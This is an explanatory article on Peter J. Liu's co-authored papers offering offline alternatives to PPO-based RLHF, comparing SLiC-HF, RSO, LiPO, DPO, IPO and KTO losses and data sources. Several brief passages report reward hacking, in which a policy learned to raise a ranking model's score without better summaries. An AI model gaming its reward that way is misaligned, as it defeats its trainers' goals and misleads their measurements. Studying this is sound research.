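# Peter J. Liu's case for simpler offline alternatives to PPO-based RLHF

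## What PPO-based RLHF involves and what Liu's papers object to

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and the language model is then trained to write responses that score well. Early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, for the last step. PPO works, but it needs several large models at once, and the language model must generate new text throughout training.

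Between 2023 and 2024, Peter J. Liu, a machine learning researcher then at Google DeepMind, co-authored three papers that each proposed an alternative to PPO-based RLHF. They are *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called RSO, and *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024). Tianqi Liu, not Peter J. Liu, is listed first on the second and third papers. In all three methods, the language model learns from a fixed set of ranked responses, and training is much more like ordinary fine-tuning than reinforcement learning.

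### From example summaries to PPO

The PPO system that Liu and his co-authors had in mind came from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a pretrained model to predict the summaries that the posts' writers had supplied. The resulting SFT model imitates good and bad examples alike, which is why they trained it further. Hired labellers then compared about 64,000 pairs of summaries and picked the better summary in each pair.

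From these choices the team fitted a reward model, which reads a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that people should choose the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time. Writing $y^+$ for the summary the labeller chose and $y^-$ for the other, training minimises

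$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

Only differences enter this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

Then comes PPO. The language model, which reinforcement learning treats as a "policy" $\pi$ (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a summary and receives the reward

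$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

The second term is a charge for drifting. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to write this particular summary, it pays $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, so the objective of the whole exercise is

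$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores are unreliable on other text.

The subscript $y \sim \pi$ means that the average is over responses sampled from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so PPO must then generate new responses, which takes most of the computation.

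PPO also needs another model, a value network, which predicts the reward a finished summary will earn from the post and the words generated so far. PPO uses these predictions to divide credit among tokens, because it treats each token as a separate action but the reward arrives only when the summary is complete. It raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than predicted, lowers it for the rest, and clips each update so that no single batch changes the policy much. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters, because training a shared network could damage the policy early on, and they made it as large as the policy.

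PPO-based RLHF improved summaries enough to justify its complexity. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. Liu and his co-authors accepted that gain and looked for a way to achieve it with fewer resources.

### Offline and online, on-policy and off-policy

In one example of offline training, an SFT model writes eight summaries of a Reddit post, a ranking model (a model that reads two summaries and picks the better) sorts them into pairs, and the policy trains on those pairs for a thousand steps. The training is offline because no new summaries are added. At step one, the summaries are on-policy because the model being trained wrote them. By step 500, the policy has changed and would write different summaries, so the original eight are now off-policy.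 If OpenAI's model had written them, they would have been off-policy from the start.

If the policy writes eight new summaries at step 500 and learns from them, training is online. If it learns from them immediately, the data are also on-policy. If it stores them and is still using them at step 700, training is still online, but the data are off-policy. *BPO* (2024), a paper on online preference training, treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning and notes that off-policy data help less as the gap between their source and the policy widens. *Humanline* (2025) follows a looser shorthand, common in the literature, in which "online" means online and on-policy, and "offline" means offline and off-policy.

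A second confusion is over "online" and "offline", which in the argument over PPO refer to whether the policy trains on new responses it generates, but elsewhere can refer to how human feedback is collected. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO, yet they describe a move "entirely to the offline setting", meaning that they collected human labels in large batches between training runs. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) calls RLHF offline if the fitted reward model has no influence on which responses receive labels. By that definition, a single round of the OpenAI procedure is offline, even though it uses PPO.

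### Liu's part in the papers

Liu came to preference training from summarisation and pretraining. He was the last of nine authors on T5, Google's 2020 text-to-text model. All three preference papers use T5 for their policies and ranking models. Liu also co-authored PEGASUS, a summarisation model. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) introduced sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC, in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, and tested it on PEGASUS.

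That 2022 paper already contains a brief version of the argument. SLiC did not yet use human preferences. The fine-tuned model wrote several candidate texts, and further training raised the probability of those closest to a reference text. But the paper already described SLiC, in contrast to reinforcement learning, as "a one-time offline process that avoids costly online decoding processes" (decoding is the generation of text). SLiC-HF keeps the process but replaces similarity to a reference with human preference.

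Peter Liu is last of six authors on both SLiC papers, sixth of seven on RSO and eleventh of twelve on LiPO. Yao Zhao is first author of the SLiC papers, and Tianqi Liu is first author of the other two. The last author is often a senior researcher, but author order doesn't show which arguments were Peter Liu's. No post or talk by him on PPO or RLHF has turned up, so his views are inferred from papers he co-wrote.

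Liu has since left Google. His University of Toronto page, which names Radford Neal and Brendan Frey as his former supervisors, links to a company called Twenty Labs. LLMpeople, a third-party directory, lists him as a co-founder. In a job advertisement titled *Founding Software Engineer*, Twenty Labs describes itself as an applied research lab that builds AI for knowledge workers, beginning with finance.

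### The cost argument

Zhao and colleagues make the case against PPO most fully in SLiC-HF, where they compare PPO's resource requirements with those of their own method. In the table, $p$ is the number of policy parameters, and the SLiC-HF column describes the version that trains on ranked samples from the SFT model.

| | PPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Models besides the policy | reward, value, SFT | ranking |
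| Weights in memory during training | $4p$ | $p$ |
| Parameters updated at each step | $2p$ | $p$ |
| Responses generated | 1 million | 800,000 |
| Responses generated in parallel | within one batch | across the whole training set |
| Reuse of the encoded prompt | no | yes |

PPO's four networks were all the same size in the OpenAI work, and trainers usually hold all four in memory for speed. At 6.7 billion parameters per network and two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 54 gigabytes, compared with 13 for the single network SLiC-HF keeps in memory. SLiC-HF needs only one because the ranking model is used only before training starts, and because SLiC-HF's loss keeps the policy close to the SFT model without a second copy of the weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the freed memory for a larger policy.

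The fourfold saving covers only the memory for weights. Training also stores gradients and running statistics for every parameter it updates, and PPO updates two networks while SLiC-HF updates one. With three extra numbers per updated parameter, a common amount, the totals become $10p$ for PPO and $4p$ for SLiC-HF, a saving of two and a half times. The $p$ in the SLiC-HF column also leaves out the ranking model. In the experiments, this model had 11 billion parameters and the main policy had 770 million, because smaller ranking models did not train reliably. SLiC-HF therefore still requires training and running a model fourteen times the size of the policy, even if that model is no longer in memory when policy training starts.

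The stronger part of the argument is about time. The two methods generate a similar number of responses. (The table lists 800,000 for SLiC-HF, though the accompanying text gives eight for each of 123,169 posts, or about 985,000.) PPO generated its million summaries in batches of 512, and each batch had to wait for the previous update, so generation took nearly 2,000 sequential rounds. In SLiC-HF, every summary comes from the same fixed SFT model, so all of them can be generated in parallel, and each long Reddit post needs encoding only once for its eight short summaries. A training step then takes about as long as a fine-tuning step, because the training loop involves no generation.

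Tianqi Liu and colleagues report in the RSO paper that sampling and ranking took less than a tenth of total training time, even though they sampled 64 responses per prompt. For 117,000 Reddit posts, that comes to about 7.5 million responses, several times what PPO used. LiPO needs more computation for labelling, because its ranking model compares every response in a list with every other and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. But this labelling, like RSO's, is done before training.

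No one timed PPO in this work. Zhao and colleagues considered the OpenAI implementation hard to reproduce and tune, and compared their model with summaries that the OpenAI team had already released. Their argument that SLiC-HF is faster is therefore based on how the two procedures are designed. The designs are good evidence that SLiC-HF should be faster on the same hardware, but they don't show how many hours it would save.

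SLiC-HF also makes two conjectures about quality. The first is that its training is more stable than PPO's because it compares only finished summaries. Judging how good a summary will be from its opening words is hard even for a person, so the value network's forecasts may be noisy, and PPO feeds that noise into its updates. The paper reports no experiment that isolates this effect. The second is that people judge responses in pairs while PPO needs a score for each response alone, and converting comparisons into scores loses information. The paper's ranking model agreed with human choices 73.2% of the time and its reward model 71.3%. That loss is small, and PPO could avoid some of it by scoring responses as the RSO paper does, using a ranking model to compare each response with a fixed baseline.

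### What the papers claim, and what they leave open

SLiC-HF describes its method in the abstract as a "competitive alternative to the PPO RLHF implementation used in past work". This claim covers only one implementation and, given the experiments, one summarisation task. The paper's list of contributions makes the stronger claim that the recipe outperforms RLHF on that task.

RSO repeats the complaint about four models and adds that RLHF is unstable in training. It has no PPO baseline. Tianqi Liu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they "lack expertise on RLHF", and they rely on earlier evidence that direct preference optimization (DPO), a rival offline method from May 2023, can compete with RLHF. LiPO objects to the memory, tuning and sampling inside the training loop that PPO requires, but compares its own method only with other alternatives to PPO. Only the first of the three papers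 includes a comparison with PPO.

These objections contain two separate claims. The first is that PPO is unnecessary because a trainer can do without the value network, clipping and token-by-token credit assignment. The second is that online generation is unnecessary because the policy learns as much from responses collected beforehand as it would from new ones. Either claim could be true without the other. REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, can run without a value network but still generates responses during training. *Humanline* describes an offline form of PPO that trains on static data.

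The claims are easy to merge because the popular alternatives drop both explicit reinforcement learning and sampling from the model. The ICLR Blogposts article *RLHF without RL* explains that DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF by supervised learning, without either. SLiC-HF had dropped both slightly earlier, but the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, records that it did not catch on and attributes this to a mixture of luck and effectiveness.

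The argument about computation is mostly about generating samples during training. Any online algorithm has to wait for each batch, whereas the value network and the memory it uses are specific to PPO as OpenAI ran it. The later papers are cautious about whether online generation is worth the extra computation. Tianqi Liu and colleagues recommend RSO's samples partly because they are "closer to on-policy online RLHF", and list online variants as future work. LiPO names the offline setting as a limitation and suggests drawing the lists from the policy as it trains, to reduce the mismatch between the responses it learns from and those it would now write.

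## The loss functions that replace PPO: SLiC, DPO, IPO, KTO and LiPO

When the preference pairs are fixed, gradient descent on a loss function can train the policy without PPO. The loss depends on the probabilities that the policy gives to the two responses in a pair, and it gets smaller as the policy comes to favour the better one. SLiC, DPO and IPO differ mainly in the shape of this function.

### SLiC-HF's hinge

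For a preferred summary $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, Zhao and colleagues minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y^+|x) + \log \pi(y^-|x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}}|x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss. It is zero when the log-probability of the preferred summary exceeds that of the rejected one by at least the margin $\delta$, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. The experiments used $\delta = 1$, so this term reaches zero when the preferred summary is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

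Suppose the policy gives a preferred summary a log-probability of −40 and its rival −38. The gap is −2, so with a margin of 1 the hinge loss is 3, and training raises the preferred summary's log-probability and lowers the rival's. Another pair, at −35 and −37, has a gap of 2. Its loss is 0, so it has no further effect on training unless later updates shrink the gap below 1.

The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss (cross-entropy) on a reference text $y_{\text{ref}}$, weighted by $\lambda$. It serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. The reference text can be the human-written summary or the best of the SFT model's own samples. The choice made little difference. The ranking model rated the resulting summaries above human-written ones 86.2% and 85.5% of the time.

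SLiC-HF's hinge loss compares raw probabilities, which is a flaw because long responses and rare words have low probability whatever their quality. A pair can therefore start far short of the margin, or already past it, for reasons unrelated to what people preferred. DPO avoids this by measuring each response's probability relative to its probability under the reference policy.

### DPO's shortcut through the RLHF objective

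DPO starts from the objective that PPO pursues, reward minus a KL penalty. That objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy is the SFT model with every response reweighted by its reward. If $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to other responses. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it, and the formula can't be used directly to generate text.

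Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the log-ratio gap

$$g = \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^-|x)}$$

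and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta g)$. This is the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used to fit their reward model, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the reward. DPO therefore fits a reward model and a policy in one step, because they are the same network.

### One gap, three losses

In the RSO paper, Tianqi Liu and colleagues showed how close SLiC and DPO are. Both train a classifier that predicts which of two responses people prefer. DPO is logistic regression on the gap $g$. If SLiC's raw probabilities are also divided by the reference policy's, SLiC becomes the corresponding support-vector machine, a classifier that ignores examples it already gets right by a safe margin. They call this version hinge-norm:

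$$\max(0,\; 1 - \gamma g)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the scale of the gap. DPO fixes it at $\beta$, but the RSO paper tunes it separately because a larger $\gamma$ means trusting the labels more. A value of 0.05 worked better than 0.005 or 0.5 and gives a margin of $1/\gamma = 20$, compared with 1 in SLiC-HF.

IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a squared loss on the same gap:

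$$\Big(g - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With $\gamma = \tau = 0.05$, the three losses are:

| Log-ratio gap | Hinge-norm | Logistic (DPO) | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.20 | 400 |

The gap is 0 at the start of training because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. Small changes in token probabilities can produce a gap of 10. For two 40-token summaries, it is reached if each token of the preferred one becomes 13% more likely and each token of the other becomes 12% less likely.

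The three columns use different units, so their values can't be compared, but the direction in which each loss pushes the gap can. At a gap of 10, the hinge and logistic losses still fall as the gap widens, while IPO is at its minimum. At 30, the hinge loss is flat, so the pair no longer affects training. The logistic loss still widens the gap, with a gradient a little over a third of its initial size that never reaches zero. IPO pushes the gap back towards 10.

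Generalized preference optimization (GPO), which Tang and colleagues published in 2024, treats all three losses as convex functions of the scaled gap and allows other convex functions in their place.

The RSO experiments compared three losses on the same pairs, sampled from the SFT model. The language model PaLM 2 judged the trained policies' outputs against human-written summaries and, in a dialogue task, against responses that people had preferred. On Reddit summaries, the policies won 69.0% of the time with the logistic loss, 68.5% with hinge-norm and 67.3% with the raw hinge. On dialogue the figures were 39.6%, 36.0% and 30.7%. On both tasks, normalising by the reference policy mattered more than the choice between hinge and logistic. On summaries, the raw hinge scored highest with the ranking model that had labelled its training pairs but lowest with PaLM 2. The RSO paper calls this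 reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned to raise its ranking-model score without improving the summaries.

### Why IPO has a target

IPO's target addresses a problem DPO has with unanimous preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. With $\beta = 0.05$, DPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 17, where the predicted preference is also 70%. If 99% of people agree, the best gap is 92. If everyone agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no best gap. The KL penalty in the original objective was meant to keep the policy near the reference, but in this case it doesn't, whatever the value of $\beta$.

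Most datasets have one label per pair, which makes every preference in them unanimous. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents IPO as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit deterministic preferences. For the same three levels of agreement, IPO's best gaps are 4, 9.8 and 10, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect on the policy.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes IPO as robust to noisy labels on the grounds that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence, which is only partly right. A wrong label can't drive the gap beyond IPO's target, but the gradient of IPO's squared loss grows with the gap's distance from that target. If the policy has correctly learned to favour the response labelled worse, IPO penalises it heavily, whereas the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to the gap never exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude.

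### KTO: one response at a time

All these losses need two responses to the same prompt, but many products collect simpler feedback: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains models on this feedback. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

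Let $h$ be the log-ratio of one response. The KTO loss is

$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(h - z_0))\big] \;\text{ if good}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - h))\big] \;\text{ if bad}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy. If $z_0 = 2$, $\beta = 0.05$ and both weights are 1, a response with a log-ratio of 12 has a loss of 0.38 if people marked it good and 0.62 if they marked it bad. The loss flattens at both ends, so a response whose log-ratio is far above or below $z_0$ has little effect on training. *Humanline* explains that training does not backpropagate through $z_0$, which only sets where the loss flattens.

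The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for lopsided data, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends KTO when, say, 90% of responses are marked good. But KTO can't use the information that one answer was preferred to another on the same prompt, and it counts a thumbs-up for a trivial question as much as one for a hard question.

### LiPO: whole lists instead of pairs

LiPO, by contrast, uses more information about each prompt. Tianqi Liu and colleagues sorted responses with methods that web search engines use to sort documents by relevance. For each prompt, the SFT model writes eight responses, and the ranking model compares every pair. A response's label $\psi$ is its average probability of winning those comparisons.

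The favoured version, LiPO-λ, applies DPO's logistic loss to every pair in the list, but gives the pairs different weights:

$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|G_i - G_j\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D_i} - \frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

The score $s$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The gain $G = 2^{\psi} - 1$ depends on a response's label, and the discount $D = \log(1 + \text{rank})$ depends on where the policy currently ranks it.

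Suppose one list of three responses has labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another has 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. DPO treats the two lists identically because the order is the same, even though the best response is far better than the worst in the first list and the ranking model scores the two almost equally in the second. The gains of the best and worst responses differ by 0.98 in the first list and 0.02 in the second, so LiPO-λ gives that pair about fifty times as much weight in the first list.

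The discount concentrates training on the top of the list. With base-2 logarithms, $1/D$ is 1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the first three ranks, so the discount factor is 0.37 for the two responses the policy ranks first and second, and 0.13 for those it ranks second and third. The product $\Delta$ is how much a standard measure of ranking quality would change if the two responses swapped places.

In tests with a 770-million-parameter policy, PaLM 2 judged LiPO-λ's Reddit summaries better than human-written ones 68.3% of the time (±1.1), compared with 67.1% (±1.2) for DPO trained on all pairs from the same lists. The 95% intervals overlap. On AnthropicHH, the dialogue task, LiPO-λ won 47.9% of the time (±1.0) and DPO 44.8% (±1.0), and these intervals do not overlap. Human raters also chose among LiPO-λ and two forms of DPO. For summaries, they picked LiPO-λ 40% of the time and ordinary DPO 19%. For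 dialogue, they picked LiPO-λ 27% of the time and ordinary DPO 20%. The paper gives no intervals for the raters' choices.

LiPO-λ's lead on dialogue was no longer clear with a larger policy of 11 billion parameters. It led by 1.0 points on dialogue and 1.4 on summaries, but the intervals overlapped on both. On OpenAssistant conversations, which people had ranked directly, it scored 27.1% against 25.5%, a difference of two or three responses across only 155 validation prompts. LiPO-λ benefited from longer lists more reliably than the other losses, which supports the idea that pairwise training leaves some information unused.

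### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO, IPO, both hinges and LiPO-λ depend only on the difference between responses, which can grow even as both become less likely. If training moves the preferred response's log-ratio to +5 and the rejected one's to −5, the gap is 10. Moving them to −5 and −15 gives the same gap and the same loss, but makes the preferred response about 150 times less likely than when training began. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, and no one has checked whether those are any good.

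This happens in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses dropped sharply after DPO, on both training and test data. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When the two answers had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one, so a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" could become more likely to say "Yes". *Unintentional Unalignment* also notes that displacement isn't always harmful, since the probability may go to other good answers.

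SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term offers some protection, because it raises the probability of a specific text that people wrote or the ranking model chose. Tianqi Liu and colleagues dropped the term from RSO after finding that it barely helped. PaLM 2's win rate was 67.3% without it and between 67.4% and 67.8% at weights from 0.5 to 500. The small effect at a weight of 500 is odd, since the term should have far outweighed the hinge loss. The team measured only win rates, not likelihoods, and kept the best-scoring checkpoint from each run, which could have hidden any later deterioration.

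Others have since added similar terms back. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Smaug, a 2024 variant of DPO that keeps likelihoods high when two responses differ by only a few words, where DPO can lose accuracy.

It is less clear whether such terms improve the final model. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested Cal-DPO, which adds a positive target for the preferred response's own log-ratio. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Cal-DPO won 15.2% of its comparisons on the ArenaHard benchmark, while the same model trained with DPO won 19.0%. They also tested ORPO, a loss that normally includes a fine-tuning term. Starting from an SFT model, it scored 24.1% on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, without the term and 13.4% with it. Preventing the likelihood from falling therefore does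 not by itself improve the responses, though a fall is a good reason to inspect the model.

### How much the choice of loss matters

The largest recent test of DPO variants found little difference between them. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, and measured accuracy on grade-school maths problems. None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO. The hinge version scored 0.1 points higher than DPO, KTO 0.7 points higher, GPO 1.2 and IPO 2.6.

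This does not prove that the losses are equivalent. Results varied so much between runs that even ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant after Li corrected for 19 comparisons. Li also ran each variant at its default settings. The ranking changed with model size as well. SimPO, which does not use a reference policy, came last at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%.

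Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, DPO and IPO won 91.2% and 91.4% of comparisons. On harder instruction-following tasks, results depended mainly on whether a loss compared two responses or treated each one separately. With the 8-billion-parameter model, losses that compared responses scored 19.0–21.5% on ArenaHard, while the others scored 13.5–17.3%. In LiPO's experiments on summaries, two losses that fitted each response's label separately also did worse, winning 40% and 49%, compared with 67% for DPO.

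SLiC did much worse in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), in which Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google Research compared 2-billion-parameter models with the SFT model they started from. SLiC won 48–52% of the time, no better than chance, while KTO won 52–59% and DPO 62–69%. IPO won 66–69% on summaries but 48–51% on dialogue. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' human raters had chosen SLiC-HF as the best of four options 73% of the time, and its SFT model 5% of the time. The newer test has serious limits. It used 200 prompts, which leaves a margin of error of about seven points either way, and its judge was right about 70% of the time. Its version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, an advantage that offline methods don't have.

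Changes to the data can have larger effects. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the loss fixed and varied the quality of the responses. Improving the preferred responses while holding the quality gap within each pair roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Widening the gap without changing the preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. This fits their theoretical result that DPO can't raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the distribution the pairs come from. The result is idealised, since a real network also generalises from similar responses.

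Those gains come from a different model and benchmark than Li's, so the numbers can't be compared directly. The RSO experiments allow a fairer comparison because they varied both loss and data. On dialogue, replacing DPO's logistic loss with hinge-norm while using the same pairs lowered the score by 3.6 points. Keeping the logistic loss but replacing the existing human-labelled pairs with ranked samples from the SFT model raised it by 15.6.

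## Where the compared responses come from: existing data, the model's own samples, and RSO

The simplest way to get preference pairs is to use ones that people have already labelled. Zhao and colleagues call this SLiC-HF-direct. For Reddit summaries, the policy trains on OpenAI's 64,000 comparisons of summaries from several other models. This doesn't require training a ranking model or generating new summaries, but the policy learns to choose between texts that it might never generate itself.

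In the "sample-rank" version, the SFT model generates several responses to each prompt, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons labels them. RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization) adds a filter before the labelling that discards many of these responses, so that the remaining ones resemble what a fully trained policy would generate.

### Direct against sample-rank in SLiC-HF

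Zhao and colleagues used Reddit summaries to compare direct training, sample-rank, and further fine-tuning on good examples alone. The win rate is how often the 11-billion-parameter ranking model placed the policy's summary above the human-written one.

| Training after SFT | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the summaries people preferred | 51.7% | 31.2 |
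| Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank, labels from a reward model | 82.4% | 38.4 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank, labels from the ranking model | 86.2% | 38.0 |

Sample-rank scored 21 points higher than fine-tuning on the best of eight samples. Both used the same SFT model and ranking model, but sample-rank also learns from the worse responses. Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF, choosing its summaries 73% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 5% of the time.

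The evidence that a model's own samples are better than existing pairs is weaker. Sample-rank's lead over direct training is 3.3 points, but the same ranking model labelled its pairs and judged the results. When a reward model labelled the pairs instead, sample-rank scored slightly below direct training. The lead could come from more accurate labels, or from the policy learning to produce responses that this ranking model ranks highly. The human raters did not compare sample-rank with direct training.

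Stability is a better argument for sample-rank. During direct training, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer throughout. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data included other models' summaries, which differ from what the SFT model would write. The ranking model selected the checkpoint that scored 82.9%, so even this result needed a ranking model to decide when to stop. Sample-rank converged reliably, though its summaries were also much longer than the SFT model's.

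Generating more samples barely helped. With 64 per post instead of eight, the win rate rose from 86.2% to 86.4%.

### How RSO chooses its samples

RSO starts from a statistical objection to both DPO and SLiC-HF. DPO's formula relates people's preferences to the optimal policy and holds for any pair of responses, so the source of the responses wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. But when data is limited, the estimate of that policy is most accurate for responses like those in the pairs, so Tianqi Liu and colleagues want pairs drawn from the optimal policy.

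Nobody can sample from that policy before training has found it. But the solution to the RLHF objective describes it as the SFT model with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and both the SFT model and an estimate of the reward are available. Rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, draws from a distribution that is hard to sample by drawing from an easier one and throwing some of the results away. For each prompt, RSO works as follows:

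1. The SFT model writes 64 responses.
2. The ranking model compares each response with a baseline, which is another random sample from the SFT model. The log-odds that the response wins are its reward $r$. A reward of 0 means an even chance, and a reward of 2 means an 88% chance.
3. The algorithm accepts each response with probability $\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates it has not yet accepted.
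4. It removes the accepted responses, recalculates $r_{\max}$ and goes through the rest again, until it has eight.
5. The ranking model labels four pairs made from the eight, and the policy trains on them with a logistic or hinge loss.

RSO accepts a response with probability proportional to the ratio of its likelihood under the optimal policy $\pi_r$ to its likelihood under the SFT model. This ratio is $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. Dividing it by its largest value gives the acceptance probability, and $Z(x)$, which can't be computed, cancels as it does in DPO.

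Suppose four responses have rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. On the first pass, their chances of acceptance are:

| Reward | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, RSO favours the best response but sometimes keeps weaker ones. As $\beta$ approaches 0, each pass accepts only the best remaining response, so eight passes keep the top eight of the 64. This is best-of-N sampling, which the developers of Llama 2 and Anthropic's early assistant also called "rejection sampling". As $\beta$ grows, RSO accepts everything and becomes ordinary sample-rank.

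The right $\beta$ depends on how far the reward can be trusted. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives best-of-N, which relies entirely on the reward and so invites reward hacking. Tianqi Liu and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit summaries, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. It beat best-of-N even though the judge was the same ranking model that had supplied the rewards.

They also prove that, as the number of candidates goes to infinity, the accepted responses are draws from $\pi_r$, with an average acceptance rate of

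$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

If the four responses in the example are equally common, this is 38% at $\beta = 0.5$.

The theorem shows only that $\pi_r$ is the best policy according to the ranking model, which agreed with human choices 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on dialogue. It also assumes infinitely many candidates, while the algorithm has 64 and must select eight. If the acceptance rate is very low, it takes roughly the best remaining response on each pass and behaves more like best-of-N.

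The experiments also differ from the theory, where $\beta$ and the loss's scale $\gamma$ are equal. RSO worked best with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, and did worse when both were 0.5 or both were 0.05.

### How much each source adds

The main RSO experiments trained 770-million-parameter policies on all three sources. With the logistic loss, the results were:

| | Direct | Sample-rank | RSO |
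|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, PaLM 2 win rate | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Summaries, human raters' choice | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| Dialogue, PaLM 2 win rate | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Dialogue, human raters' choice | 15% | 22% | 31% |

The PaLM 2 win rates are again measured against reference texts, while the human raters saw the three policies' outputs side by side and picked the best one or none.

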